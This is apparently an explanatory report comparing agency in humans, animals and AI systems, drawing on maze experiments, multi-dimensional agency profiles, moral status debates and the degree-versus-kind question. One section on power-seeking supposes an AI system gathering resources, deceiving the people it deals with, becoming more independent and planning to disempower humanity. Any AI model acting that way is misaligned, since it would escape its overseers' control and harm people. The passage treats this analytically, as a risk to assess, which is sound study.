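# Comparing agency in humans, animals and AI systems: differences in degree and in kind

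## What an agent is, and which systems are being compared

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Hardly anyone doubts that healthy adult humans have it, and most people would grant it to dogs and chimpanzees. People agree less about simpler organisms, down to bacteria, and about computer programs, partly because researchers disagree about how much more than goal pursuit agency requires. Philosophers of action, animal psychologists and computer scientists have each studied "agents" for decades, but they have meant different things by the word.

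### One maze and three kinds of navigator

Rats, people and AI systems can all find a way round an obstacle. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) compares how all three did this in the same maze, a floor of 10 by 10 removable units with a hidden goal that stayed in the same place. The whole floor was present during training. The experimenters then removed units to block the direct route, leaving only a detour to the goal. They used 25 layouts, with ten trials on each, all from different starting points. Nine rats ran on a real floor for chocolate milk. Eighteen people moved through a virtual copy in a headset, for gold stars worth money. Programs that learn from reward moved from square to square in a simulation.

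Rats and people both improved over the ten trials on each layout. People reached the goal more often than rats and took shorter routes, although the rats did better on three of the 25 layouts. The two species also spent their time in similar places, with a correlation of 0.67. One type of program, which planned by searching ahead through a model of the maze, reached the goal more often than either species in the first five trials on each layout.

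They may have done it in different ways. A navigator might have stored which turn worked at each spot, or might consult something like a map, and on an easy layout both would leave the same track. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* bases its discussion of this problem on a remark by the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call that very different mechanisms may underlie identical behaviour. The point holds even within one family of machines. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, a small text-predicting network, on routes through grids. The version that learned from random wandering formed a map-like representation of the space, while those that first learned from shortest routes relied throughout on the explicit directions in their input.

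The goals in the maze had different origins too. The rats already liked chocolate milk, the people could earn money, and the experimenters wrote the reward into the programs. The experimenters also gave the programs the correct starting value for every position on the open floor, which the rats and people had to learn by crossing it. Some philosophers would deny that the programs acted at all.

### From Davidson to the bacterium

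The most influential view in philosophy goes back to Donald Davidson's 1963 essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes this standard theory as holding that an event is an intentional action if the right sort of mental states cause it in the right way. These states make the action reasonable from the agent's own point of view, and are typically a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about. A woman in the maze turns left because she wants the star and believes that left leads to it. Later versions add intentions, because long-term plans seem to play a role that desires and beliefs alone do not. Accidents still count as the agent's doing when they result from something intentional, as when someone turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar.

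The words "in the right way" are needed to exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who intends to loosen his grip on a rope to get rid of the man hanging from it. The intention unnerves him so badly that he loses his hold. His mental states caused the movement he had in mind, but he did not let go on purpose. Such cases are still the hardest problem for the theory.

The bigger obstacle to a comparison, though, is deciding which systems have mental states. We must settle whether rats have beliefs and desires before we can ask how their agency differs from a person's. Davidson thought they don't, because he held that such attitudes require language. Others ascribe beliefs to an animal when that best explains what it does. For AI systems, the answer depends on what a belief is. On Daniel Dennett's view, it is right to ascribe beliefs whenever doing so yields good predictions, so there is no obvious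 reason not to ascribe them to a program. Realists require internal states that actually represent the world, and for them the question remains open. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no current artificial system qualifies as an agent on Davidson's terms. He objects that the theory therefore cannot distinguish a robot vacuum cleaner from a conversational program.

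Minimal accounts count simpler systems as agents. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions. An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by some norm, so that things can go well or badly for it. The activity must also help to keep the agent in existence. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all these conditions. Its goal is to go on existing, and it doesn't have to represent that goal internally.

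Whether AI systems count as agents depends on how strictly one reads the conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living organisms, but they require self-maintenance, which the artificial systems they knew lacked. Longin argues that AI systems meet the conditions because each has a boundary in its hardware or software, uses computing power for its interactions, and pursues some programmed goal such as reducing error. His argument looks weak on the last condition, because he describes the norms as generated by the system itself but then accepts norms that a programmer put there. Neither reading helps much in comparing agency across systems. If Longin is right, a data-analysis package, a bacterium and a human being are all agents. If he is wrong, the bacterium is an agent and the most capable AI system may not be, and the definition distinguishes a chimpanzee from the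 bacterium by little more than the larger stretch of space and time over which the chimpanzee acts. The notion of agency is contentious even for living things, and an essay in Quanta Magazine (2026) treats its usefulness to biology as an open question.

Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, explains why philosophers were slow to take up these cases. They mostly asked how to distinguish what an agent does, such as a deliberate kick, from what merely happens, such as the kick that follows a doctor's tap below the knee. That question assumes there is an agent, which is safe with healthy adults. Wong argues that with an infant, a bee or a chatbot, we first have to ask whether it can act at all. In computer science, by contrast, the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines the field as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions. That definition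 would make nearly any program with an input and an output an agent.

One way out is to read the standard theory as an account of one kind of agency, intentional agency, and leave room for simpler kinds. Any system that pursues goals can then be compared, and we can check separately whether it has beliefs, maintains itself or can weigh reasons (one proposal uses five separate dimensions). Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think there is still a categorical difference between a system with some agent-like qualities and an agent, which is something that things can be up to. Whether a glass gets pushed off the table can be up to a cat, and what the cat does depends on what it has learned. What a Mars rover does was prescribed by humans. By that test, they judged that language models were not yet agents, though they thought a model with a memory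 and tools might become one. Developers now build AI agents in roughly that way, so the 2024 judgment needs checking before it is applied to today's systems.

### The machines

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. A program, which the field calls an agent, starts in some state, takes an action, lands in a new state and sometimes receives a reward, which is just a number. Nobody tells it which actions to take. It has to discover which ones bring the most reward over time, and the future reward it can expect from a state is that state's *value*. De Cothi and colleagues compared three ways of learning this. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action in each state and adjusts the figure with experience; it has no record of which state leads to which. A *model-based* learner does keep such a record and searches through it for a good route before moving, which costs more computation.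 The *successor representation* lies between them. For each state $s$ the learner stores how often it expects to visit every state $s'$ from there, with later visits counting for less. Call that number $M(s,s')$ and the reward at $s'$ $R(s')$. The value of $s$ is then

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

and the learner can compare its options without any search.

When a gap appeared across a familiar route, the model-free learners tended to stay in the same area and fail. The successor representation best fit 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials, and the model-free learner fit both species worst. People also showed some signs of model-based planning early on in a new layout. These results only rank three models against one another, so they do not show that a brain computes the sum above, and a fourth model might fit better.

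A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through many layers, in which each position can draw on information from earlier ones. The model then produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training on large amounts of text sets the network's internal numbers, called weights, and further training makes the model follow instructions. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, so whatever a model picks up in a conversation lasts only as long as the text remains in its input. Two identical copies can respond differently to the same input, which is why *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) compares repeated runs rather than single replies.

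Researchers have to find out by experiment what forms inside such a network. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave eleven models statements such as "Alice has a daughter Beth" and "Beth has a daughter Carol", then asked about relations the text left unstated. Models above roughly ten billion weights mostly answered correctly, even when the names were random three-letter strings. By splicing internal states from one prompt into another, the researchers found that the models represented the family structure separately from the names, mainly as individual links that they combined when a question required it. Representing relations described in a text falls short of having a model of what will happen if one acts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports disagreement over whether language models have such a model of the effects of actions.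 The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for one, holds that language models of this design lack it in principle.

An AI agent is usually a language model in a loop. Surrounding software, called the *harness*, describes the situation in text, interprets the model's reply as an action, carries it out and returns the result to the model. Tools let the model run code or search the web, and stored notes serve as memory. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a very simple example in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave a fairly small model a text drawing of a whole grid and had it move one square at a time. It found its way around walls to the goal, though less accurately on larger grids with more walls. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key first in every run. When there was no door to open, it still picked up a key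 in 17% of runs.

Scores for such agents depend heavily on the harness. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine laboratory tasks for rodents, including mazes and lever boxes, into text. Changing only the interface moved one smaller model's success rate between 20% and 57%. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 86.7% success against 78.9% for rodents, but the comparison probably favors the model. Bugaud derived the rodent figure from published experiments that used other procedures, scored each model on whichever of three ways of drawing a task suited it best, and showed the water maze's hidden platform as a symbol in the text.

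The term "AI system" covers very different kinds of system, so a result for one kind can't be assumed to hold for the others. A chess engine can only search for good moves in one game. A prompted chatbot can write about almost anything, but it does nothing until a message arrives and affects the world only through its reader. A tool-using agent may take hundreds of steps on one instruction, changing files and sending messages along the way.

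In *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a reinforcement learner and a language model, OpenAI's o1-mini, in the same branching maze. When the two systems could see only the adjacent squares, neither collected any rewards. People and mice in versions of the same maze averaged about 16 and 19 rewards an hour, respectively. When the researchers also gave each system its coordinates and heading, the reinforcement learner found the optimal path, but only after 100,000 steps, which took about a minute of computing. The language model collected a few rewards within 600 steps, but took about seven hours and then ran out of room for its history. Newer models have since overtaken o1-mini, but the two systems tested learned in quite different ways, so a comparison needs to specify which kind of AI system it means. It also needs to specify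 which animal, since the word "animal" covers both bees and chimpanzees.

### Neighbouring ideas, and the two questions

Intelligence is skill at solving problems, but Wong notes that simple action may need no reasoning. Consciousness is having experiences, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deliberately define agency without requiring it, so a machine could in principle be an agent without being conscious. Moral responsibility requires more than action, because most philosophers tie it to free will and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will (2018), to conditions such as awareness.

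This report examines which of the capacities that make up agency differ between humans, other animals and AI systems, and whether each difference is one of degree or of kind. A difference is one of degree if both systems have the capacity and one has more of it, and one of kind if one system lacks it or does the same job by another mechanism. The blocked maze provides a possible example of each. People found shorter detours than rats, but the same model fitted both species best, which looks like a difference in degree. A model-free learner keeps no record of what leads where, so its difference from a rat looks like one of kind, although psychologists often explain an animal's habits by the same sort of stored action values that such a learner uses.

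## Describing agency by several dimensions

We learn very little about something from knowing that it is an agent, since a bacterium, a cat and a chess program may all be agents. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) proposes scoring each system separately on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. The five scores make up the system's *agency profile*. One system can be ahead of another on some dimensions and behind on others, so there may be no answer to which has more agency overall.

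### Dung's five dimensions

A system is minimally goal-directed if it seeks or maintains certain states across many kinds of situation, so that ascribing a goal to it helps to predict, understand or control what it does. Dung takes this test from Dennett and adds that the patterns are objectively there in the behaviour. Bacteria meet the test because they reliably avoid harmful substances. A chess program also meets it, since its next move is sometimes easier to predict if we assume it is trying to capture the queen. A pocket calculator does not meet it, because it gives right answers without returning to any particular state, so ascribing to it the goal of being right doesn't improve our predictions. The high level of goal-directedness requires goal-directed control, which means choosing an action based on a representation of its outcome and that outcome's current value.

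Autonomy begins with the ability to act without being prompted. Animals and the computer-controlled characters in a video game can do this, whereas a television does nothing until someone switches it on. A high level of autonomy also requires that the system's behavior depend more on what it has learned than on innate dispositions. Dung reasons that if most of its dispositions are innate, its designer still largely controls what it does. Cats count as highly autonomous because their behavior isn't stereotyped and they acquire new preferences over their lives.

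Efficacy is the degree to which a system's goal-directed behaviour changes the world without another's help. A system has none if it only presents information for a person to act on. It has a little if it exercises control itself while a person supervises and corrects it, or if it changes only a virtual world. Systems that act successfully on the physical world without assistance or monitoring, as animals do, have the most. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, therefore lack efficacy, and that their agency is diminished in that respect although they score high on the other dimensions.

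Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal, or to predict far ahead. Dung borrows that definition from a 2023 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues on increasingly "agentic" algorithms, and adds that the system must at least have learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because they lead to others. A hard-wired sequence doesn't count, however long it is. Programs trained by reinforcement learning qualify, because their training favours whatever brings the most reward in total, even when another move would bring more immediately. Dung expects all mammals and many other animals, such as scrub jays, to meet this minimum. Systems at the high end make coherent plans over long periods.

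Intentionality is the capacity to act for reasons, and even its lowest level is demanding. Dung proposes that a system has this capacity if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether a simpler creature could have it in some other way. Humans have it, and perhaps some intelligent animals do too.

The last four dimensions all presuppose the first, minimal goal-directedness. A system without it scores zero on every dimension and is not an agent. Dung imagines a robot that picks its movements at random. Its behaviour serves no purpose, so it gets no credit for autonomy or efficacy, though one might give it some because it starts its own activity and changes its surroundings unaided. Dung argues that real independence from outside control involves pursuing goals of one's own. Making the other dimensions depend on goal-directedness is a decision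 about how to use the words rather than a discovery about robots, and it seems sensible.

Dung holds that the dimensions are otherwise conceptually independent, and that a system could score high on any of the last four and low on the others. This looks slightly too strong, because learning raises a system's autonomy and is also required for planning. A system that plans therefore can't rely entirely on what its designer built in.

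Dung's low ratings for chatbots apply to language models without tools, the kind most people used in 2023. Dung judged that these models lacked even minimal autonomy and efficacy because they waited for a prompt and produced only text. Dung limits the judgment about efficacy to unaugmented models. A language model in a harness that lets it run code and edit files no longer needs a person to carry out each step, so it has more efficacy by the same definition. Its autonomy has changed less clearly, because someone usually still has to give it the task.

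Dung defends the account by its usefulness and claims six virtues for it:

1. Origin-neutrality: agency could come from evolution, engineering or some other source.
2. Multiple realisability: brains or silicon could support it.
3. A distinctive role in explanation: agency doesn't reduce to intelligence, cognition or sentience.
4. Faithfulness to established usage: each dimension comes from earlier work on agency.
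5. Determinacy: for most systems there is a fact about whether they are agents, and evidence can bear on it. An observer can watch whether a system starts unprompted, for instance, and knowing that the Go program AlphaGo simulates games in order to choose its moves is enough to know that it plans.
6. Informativeness: a profile describes how two agents differ, where a yes-or-no account can only call them both agents.

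The first two virtues won't persuade anyone who thinks that an agent must be a living body. Dung assumes at the outset that machines could be agents, reasoning that an account which excluded them couldn't describe how they differ from one another. A bigger gap is that the six virtues support using several dimensions but not these five in particular, since a different list could have all six virtues.

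### What "more agency" means

People do say that one system has more agency than another, and Dung offers two ways to understand them. They may have one dimension in mind, in which case they should name it. Taken literally, the claim is true if the first system scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Writing $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the scores of systems $A$ and $B$ on dimension $i$, $A$ has higher agency than $B$ when

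$$a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad a_j > b_j \text{ for at least one } j.$$

Mathematicians call this a partial ordering because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. The scores below, from 0 to 3, are invented to illustrate it. The coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, gets 1 for autonomy because it continues for many steps once someone has set it a task. It gets 1 for intentionality because it may have something like beliefs and be able to check its reasons, though this is disputed.

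| | Bacterium | Cat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Efficacy | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Planning | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Intentionality | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum with planning doubled | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Sum with autonomy doubled | 4 | 12 | 10 |

The cat and the coding agent both have higher agency than the bacterium, since neither ranks below it on any dimension. They can't be ranked against each other, because the cat is higher on autonomy and efficacy and the coding agent is higher on planning and intentionality.

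Whether adding up the scores breaks the deadlock depends on how the dimensions are weighted. With equal weights, the cat and the coding agent both get 9. If planning counts double, the cat gets 10 and the coding agent 12, while if autonomy counts double, the cat gets 12 and the coding agent 10. The totals also depend on how the levels are numbered. If the top level of planning were numbered 5 instead of 3, the coding agent would lead by 11 to 9 even with equal weights. The partial ordering would stay the same, because it uses only the order of the levels within each dimension.

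However, the ordering can't rank many of the cases people care about. An adult human who scored 3 on every dimension would rank above all three systems in the table, but only because the scale stops at 3. If the scale were extended so that some machine scored above people on planning, the human and the machine couldn't be ranked either.

### Other lists, and levels

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, also treat each agent as a point in a space of several dimensions, but they use seven:

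1. *Representation* of the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. *Goal-directedness*, which includes putting energy or thought into reaching goals.
3. *Expectation*, which combines the first two to assign an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. *Decision-making*, or selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis or another.
5. *Planning and self-monitoring* over sequences of actions.
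6. *Learning* from the gap between what the system expected and what happened.
7. *Autonomy*, which is exercising the other six without outside control.

They add that more sophisticated agents also have capacities such as memory for past episodes, joint planning and self-reflection.

Their examples of a low profile are a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner. The larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, yet it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room by wandering, checks the dust level from time to time and switches itself on when it is high enough. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as one keeps its limits in mind. A grain of sand might follow the same path through the water as the larva, but it wouldn't be using information or energy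 to get anywhere.

The two accounts treat learning differently. Dung makes it part of high autonomy, so a language model that learned nearly everything it knows but waits for a prompt simply scores low. On the longer list it can get a high mark for one capacity and a low mark for the other, which seems the better description. (Even then one has to say whether the mark for learning covers training or only what happens afterwards, when the weights stay fixed.)

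Efficacy, however, is missing from the list of seven. Chai and Railton describe smart glasses that watch someone do a task and adapt their instructions as the work goes on. Such a system might do quite well on representation and planning, but it has no efficacy by Dung's definition, because the wearer makes all the movements that change the world.

The seven capacities also depend on one another. A system that represents nothing can't form expectations, so a zero for representation means a zero for expectation. Chai and Railton regard this dependence as a strength, because capacities that work together let a system pursue a goal over time. But it also means a seven-number profile contains fewer than seven separate pieces of information, and adding up the scores would count some abilities more than once.

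A third approach divides agency into levels. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) summarises a May 2026 symposium at which the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished three levels. Minimal agency is goal-directed behaviour with adaptive autonomy and interaction with an environment. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency, which Sebo associated most closely with adult humans, adds reflection, self-assessment and the ability to revise one's beliefs and desires in light of reasons. Like Dung, he wanted to ask about particular capacities instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

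Levels, unlike profiles, assume that capacities come in a fixed order. A system on the third level must have all the capacities of the first two, so any two systems on different levels can be ranked. Michael Tomasello's types of agent are ordered in the same way. A fixed order may fairly describe how agency developed in animals, since an animal that could reflect on its reasons but couldn't start moving by itself would not have survived long. But engineers don't have to follow that order. A chatbot that could assess its reasons but did nothing until it received a message would have part of Sebo's third level while arguably lacking part of the first, so it would have no obvious place in the scheme. Its profile would show a high score for one capacity and a low score for the other.

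Moral or legal consequences are easier to attach to three levels than to a point in five dimensions. But the levels are defined so that adult humans are at the top. Some participants at the symposium asked whether accounts centred on reflective self-awareness describe agency in general or one culture's idea of a person. That question also applies in part to Dung's account, because its intentionality dimension is modelled on human reflection too.

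### Choosing the dimensions and reading the scores

One worry about profiles is that whoever chooses the dimensions decides the result. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook surveyed properties that philosophers, biologists, social scientists, psychologists and AI researchers had linked to agency, merged those that overlapped and arrived at eight dimensions. Autonomy and goal-directedness appear again, along with reflexivity (reflecting on one's preferences and reasons), structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence. Crook calls the survey selective and the result far from perfect.

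The choice of dimensions affects which systems can be ranked. In the invented example, the coding agent had higher agency than the bacterium. Adding embodiment to the list puts the bacterium, which has a body and maintains it, ahead of the coding agent on that dimension, so neither ranks above the other. The cat still exceeds the bacterium. Extra dimensions tend to remove rankings. If the scores on different dimensions were unrelated and never tied, the chance that one of two random systems exceeded the other on every dimension would be $2^{1-d}$ for $d$ dimensions, which is one in 16 for Dung's five and one in 128 for Crook's eight. Real capacities tend to go together, so the true chances are probably higher, but they would still fall as dimensions were added.

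A list of dimensions should fit a purpose, and one can judge it by whether it helps to explain anything. Crook wanted a small set that captures how the systems discussed in the literature differ. Dung wanted one that would be useful for comparing humans, animals and AI systems and for questions in AI ethics. Neither list has to be the true one. Researchers could bias a comparison by choosing the dimensions after seeing which system they favour. To avoid this, they can fix the list beforehand and check whether the conclusion also holds on someone else's list. The conclusion that the cat has more agency than the bacterium seems likely to hold on any of these lists, but whether the coding agent has more agency than the bacterium clearly depends on which list is used.

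A score may not mean the same thing for different systems. A scrub jay that hides food for the next morning plans over many hours but few steps, whereas a coding agent might plan hundreds of steps and finish within the hour. Which has the longer planning horizon depends on whether one counts time or steps. Scores also vary with the setting. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) point out that a self-driving car may have more agency on a highway than in a busy city centre, and that human drivers vary in this way too. An AI agent's score also depends on the software around the model, as it did on Bugaud's rodent tasks.

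Symons and Abumusab treat this variation as a reason to prefer degrees and dimensions to a single threshold, since calling the car simply "an agent" or "not an agent" would hide the difference between the two roads. They are probably right, but each score should then be reported with the setting it applies to. A car would get a range of scores for efficacy, and a cautious researcher would rank it above another system only if its lowest plausible score on every dimension at least matched the other's highest. It also helps to define levels by what a system does. "A person must carry out every action" means much the same for a chatbot and a pair of smart glasses, whereas "efficacy 0.4" would not. For planning, reporting time and number of steps separately would be less misleading than combining them. Where nobody has a test that works for both systems, the score should be left blank rather than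 recorded as zero.

A more radical objection is that agency doesn't come in degrees at all. In *Agents without Agency* (AIES 2025), Timaite and Castelle argue that people attribute agency to one another, and sometimes to machines, in social situations where somebody may have to answer for what happened. On their view, agency isn't a property that an individual has in any amount. They cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that it isn't useful to talk of having more or less agency because agency can't be measured. They call the mistake *commensuration*, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens had described as turning "qualities into quantities, difference into magnitude". They accuse AI researchers of it, including Chan and colleagues, whose definition of planning Dung adopted. They also suspect a motive, because a company may find it easier to shift blame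 onto its product if the product counts as an agent.

The objection succeeds against a single agency score. The totals in the table had the fault Timaite and Castelle complain of, and the equal sums for the cat and the coding agent meant nothing. The objection has much less force against a profile, which keeps the qualities separate and doesn't rank the cat against the coding agent. Some commensuration remains within each dimension, but levels can have an order without being amounts. For example, a person may have to carry out every action, may only supervise, or may not be involved at all, and we can rank these arrangements by independence without claiming that any of them is twice another. Timaite and Castelle also break agency into parts. They sort definitions of it by whether they include elements of flexibility, such as control over behaviour, and of accountability, such as having an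 obligation. They mark each element only as present or absent, so they object to magnitudes and to treating agency as something an individual has by itself.

They are partly right on that last point. Autonomy and efficacy concern a system's relation to whoever starts or helps it, and responsibility for a crash depends on law and convention as well as on the car. But if agency were only a matter of attribution, it would be hard to explain how anyone could be wrong about it. Dung notes that whether people attribute minds to machines depends heavily on superficial features such as looks. Whether a program fetches a key before trying a locked door doesn't depend on what an onlooker calls it. It seems best to ask separately what a system can do and whom people hold to account.

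### Moral status and power-seeking

Philosophers want profiles partly to decide which beings have *moral status*, meaning that they matter for their own sake. The dominant view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Several philosophers have recently been sympathetic to the idea that some form of agency would be enough without consciousness. Dung uses the five dimensions to ask which form of agency could be enough, without endorsing the idea.

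Minimal goal-directedness is necessary for any interests based on agency, since a system that prefers nothing has no such interests. It isn't sufficient, because a system can pursue a state that doesn't matter to it in any morally relevant way. Planning would add interests about the distant future, which may be part of what makes death bad, but it wouldn't make a system's interests matter if they didn't already. Efficacy also looks like a poor candidate for what makes interests matter, since nobody thinks that people with locked-in syndrome matter less. Dung suggests that interests might count because of intentionality, since a being that reflects on its interests and endorses them has, in a sense, come to care about them.

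If moral status required reflective endorsement, the coding agent would have a better claim to it than the cat, because the agent scores 1 for intentionality in the invented table and the cat scores 0. Most people would take that as a reason to reject the requirement. The view is much more plausible if reflective endorsement is one of several routes to moral status and sentience is another, since the cat could then qualify through sentience.

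Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, treats agency as both necessary and sufficient for moral status, and counts cats among the animals that have it. By agency Wilcox means the capacity for intentional action, and denies that this requires the ability to reflect on one's reasons. The central claim is that a being is an agent if and only if it is sentient. The argument from sentience to agency relies on a common theory of pleasure, on which a pleasant feeling comes from satisfying a desire for something for its own sake. A grower who tastes a cherry only to learn whether the crop is ripe gets no pleasure from satisfying that desire. On this theory, sentient beings have desires. A desire combined with a belief, or with something that works like one, such as a rat's mental map of its surroundings, gives the animal a reason to act. The argument from agency to sentience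 is that an agent must want at least one thing for its own sake, or nothing would move it to act, and satisfying that want produces a pleasant feeling.

The second argument is weaker. A theory of what pleasure is in creatures that feel it doesn't show that everything with an ultimate goal feels pleasure on reaching it. A chess program pursues checkmate in Dung's minimal sense, but hardly anyone thinks it enjoys winning. Wilcox could answer that the program has no real desires. That may well be true, but we would then need a way to tell real desires from behaviour that merely fits them, and how to do so for AI systems is what is in dispute.

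Sebo's position is less sweeping. In the 2026 talk, he tied moral status and responsibility more closely to intentional and rational agency than to minimal agency, which a wide range of living things have. According to Wilcox, Sebo argued in 2017 that animals capable of intentional action have the same kind of moral status as humans, insofar as humans share that kind of agency, but did not claim that agency is necessary for that status.

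Whether any of these dimensions requires consciousness remains open. Dung defines all five without it, because consciousness is so hard to investigate that tying agency to it would make agency equally hard to establish. It is therefore conceivable that a being scores highest on every dimension but has no experiences, though such a being may turn out to be impossible. Chai and Railton also treat consciousness as a further question. They see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences, but they suggest that a system that models its own states could have the beginnings of *access consciousness*, the ability to represent one's mental states and use them to guide action. A profile can't establish moral status by itself if moral status requires experience, but the intentionality score could if reflective endorsement is enough.

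Profiles are also relevant to *power-seeking*, the worry that a capable AI system would gather resources and influence because these help with almost any goal. Dung argues that at least four of the dimensions matter here. Without minimal goal-directedness, a system wouldn't seek power systematically. If it lacks autonomy or efficacy, people who notice it working against them can stop prompting or assisting it. Disempowering humanity would most likely require making a long plan and carrying it out carefully. The role of intentionality is unclear, since a system that could revise its goals might be harder to predict, or might be less inclined to seek power.

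Dung acknowledges that a system's low scores on autonomy and efficacy give only limited protection. People could use the system to harm others, or it could deceive those it deals with or find ways to become more independent. The protection also depends on someone noticing a problem in time, which is harder when an agent takes hundreds of steps on one instruction.

Crook describes a danger that low scores on some dimensions can make worse. Take a video recommender trained to maximise viewing time. Crook rates it high on goal-directedness, low to moderate on autonomy because it acts only in response to users, and very low on embodiment. People tend to recognise an agent by its body and by movement that it starts itself, so they don't treat the program as something whose goals might conflict with their own, such as getting enough sleep. Crook argues that this mismatch helps to explain digital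 addiction. If so, a low autonomy score is some reassurance about power-seeking but not about this kind of harm.

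## When a difference is one of kind

People who say that two agents differ in kind may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

A difference in kind may mean that one agent lacks a capacity altogether. A possible example is the capacity to use a scale model. The psychologists Valerie Kuhlmeier and Sarah Boysen let chimpanzees watch someone hide a miniature can of soda in a model of an enclosure, then look for the real can in the enclosure. Six of the seven chimpanzees did better than chance. When the hiding places looked alike, so that only their positions could help, just two did. The four hiding places never moved, so those two may simply have learned which place in the model went with which one in the enclosure. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) point out in *Darwin's mistake* that nobody had yet moved the hiding places on every trial. Success on that version would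 be good evidence of the capacity, but failure would count against it only if the animals were trying and had understood the game.

A second claim is that both agents do the same thing by different mechanisms. Joël Fagot and colleagues showed two baboons and two people a sample of 16 icons, either all alike or all different, and rewarded them for picking the display that matched it in that respect. Both species learned the task and coped with new icons. When the sample shrank to two icons, the people hardly noticed. The baboons fell to chance on "different" samples but did as well as before on "same" ones. Penn and colleagues infer that the baboons were judging how much variety a display contained. A standard measure of variety is entropy,

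$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the display taken up by icon type $i$. It is 0 whenever all the icons are alike. For 16 different icons it is 4, but for two different icons it is only 1, which is harder to tell from 0. To decide this sort of claim, one needs a change that should upset one mechanism and leave the other alone.

A third possibility is that the agents have similar parts but connect them differently. In a commentary published with the paper by Penn and colleagues, the psychologist Bruce Bridgeman suggests that all primates have one mechanism for turning a plan into steps and another for monitoring those steps. In humans, both came to be used for speech as well, so we can put a thought into words, take in the words as if someone else had said them, and think further about them. If that is right, blocking inner speech should impair this kind of thinking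 but leave ordinary planning and monitoring intact. The test is easier with an AI agent, because a researcher can remove the harness and see what the language model does without the loop.

Finally, the claim may be that two capacities belong to different *natural kinds*, categories that match real divisions in the world. To show that evolution can produce the same function in different ways, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that insect wings are outgrowths of the exoskeleton and bird wings are modified forelimbs. Someone explaining flight would group them together, but someone tracing descent would not. The relevant evidence is whether a grouping leads to better explanations and predictions than its rivals. So a difference in mechanism doesn't always put two capacities in different natural kinds.

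### Darwin and "Darwin's mistake"

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, was "one of degree and not of kind". He thought the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape was wider than the gap between an ape and a human, and that countless gradations filled even the wider gap.

Penn and colleagues argue that Darwin was wrong. They accept that animals learn a great deal about relations they can perceive, remember particular events and use what they remember flexibly. But they think only humans reinterpret those relations in terms of *roles*. For example, "loves" relates a lover to a loved one, whoever they are. Someone who grasps this can understand both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and can see that two situations share a structure even if nothing in them looks alike. In this respect the human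 mind comes close to what computer scientists call a *physical symbol system*, which combines separate symbols by rules that depend only on how the symbols are arranged. Penn and colleagues call their proposal the relational reinterpretation hypothesis.

Much of the evidence comes from re-examining animals' apparent successes. A chimpanzee called Sarah seemed to complete analogies between geometric shapes. Later tests showed that she was counting how many features changed within each pair, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading. She also seemed to understand that a padlock is to a key as a tin is to a tin opener, but nobody has replicated that result. In another experiment, baboons had already learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food. They still needed an average of 14,576 more trials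 before they could reliably judge whether two new objects were the same in the sense of being both food or both non-food. A person who had the general idea of sameness would presumably have needed very few.

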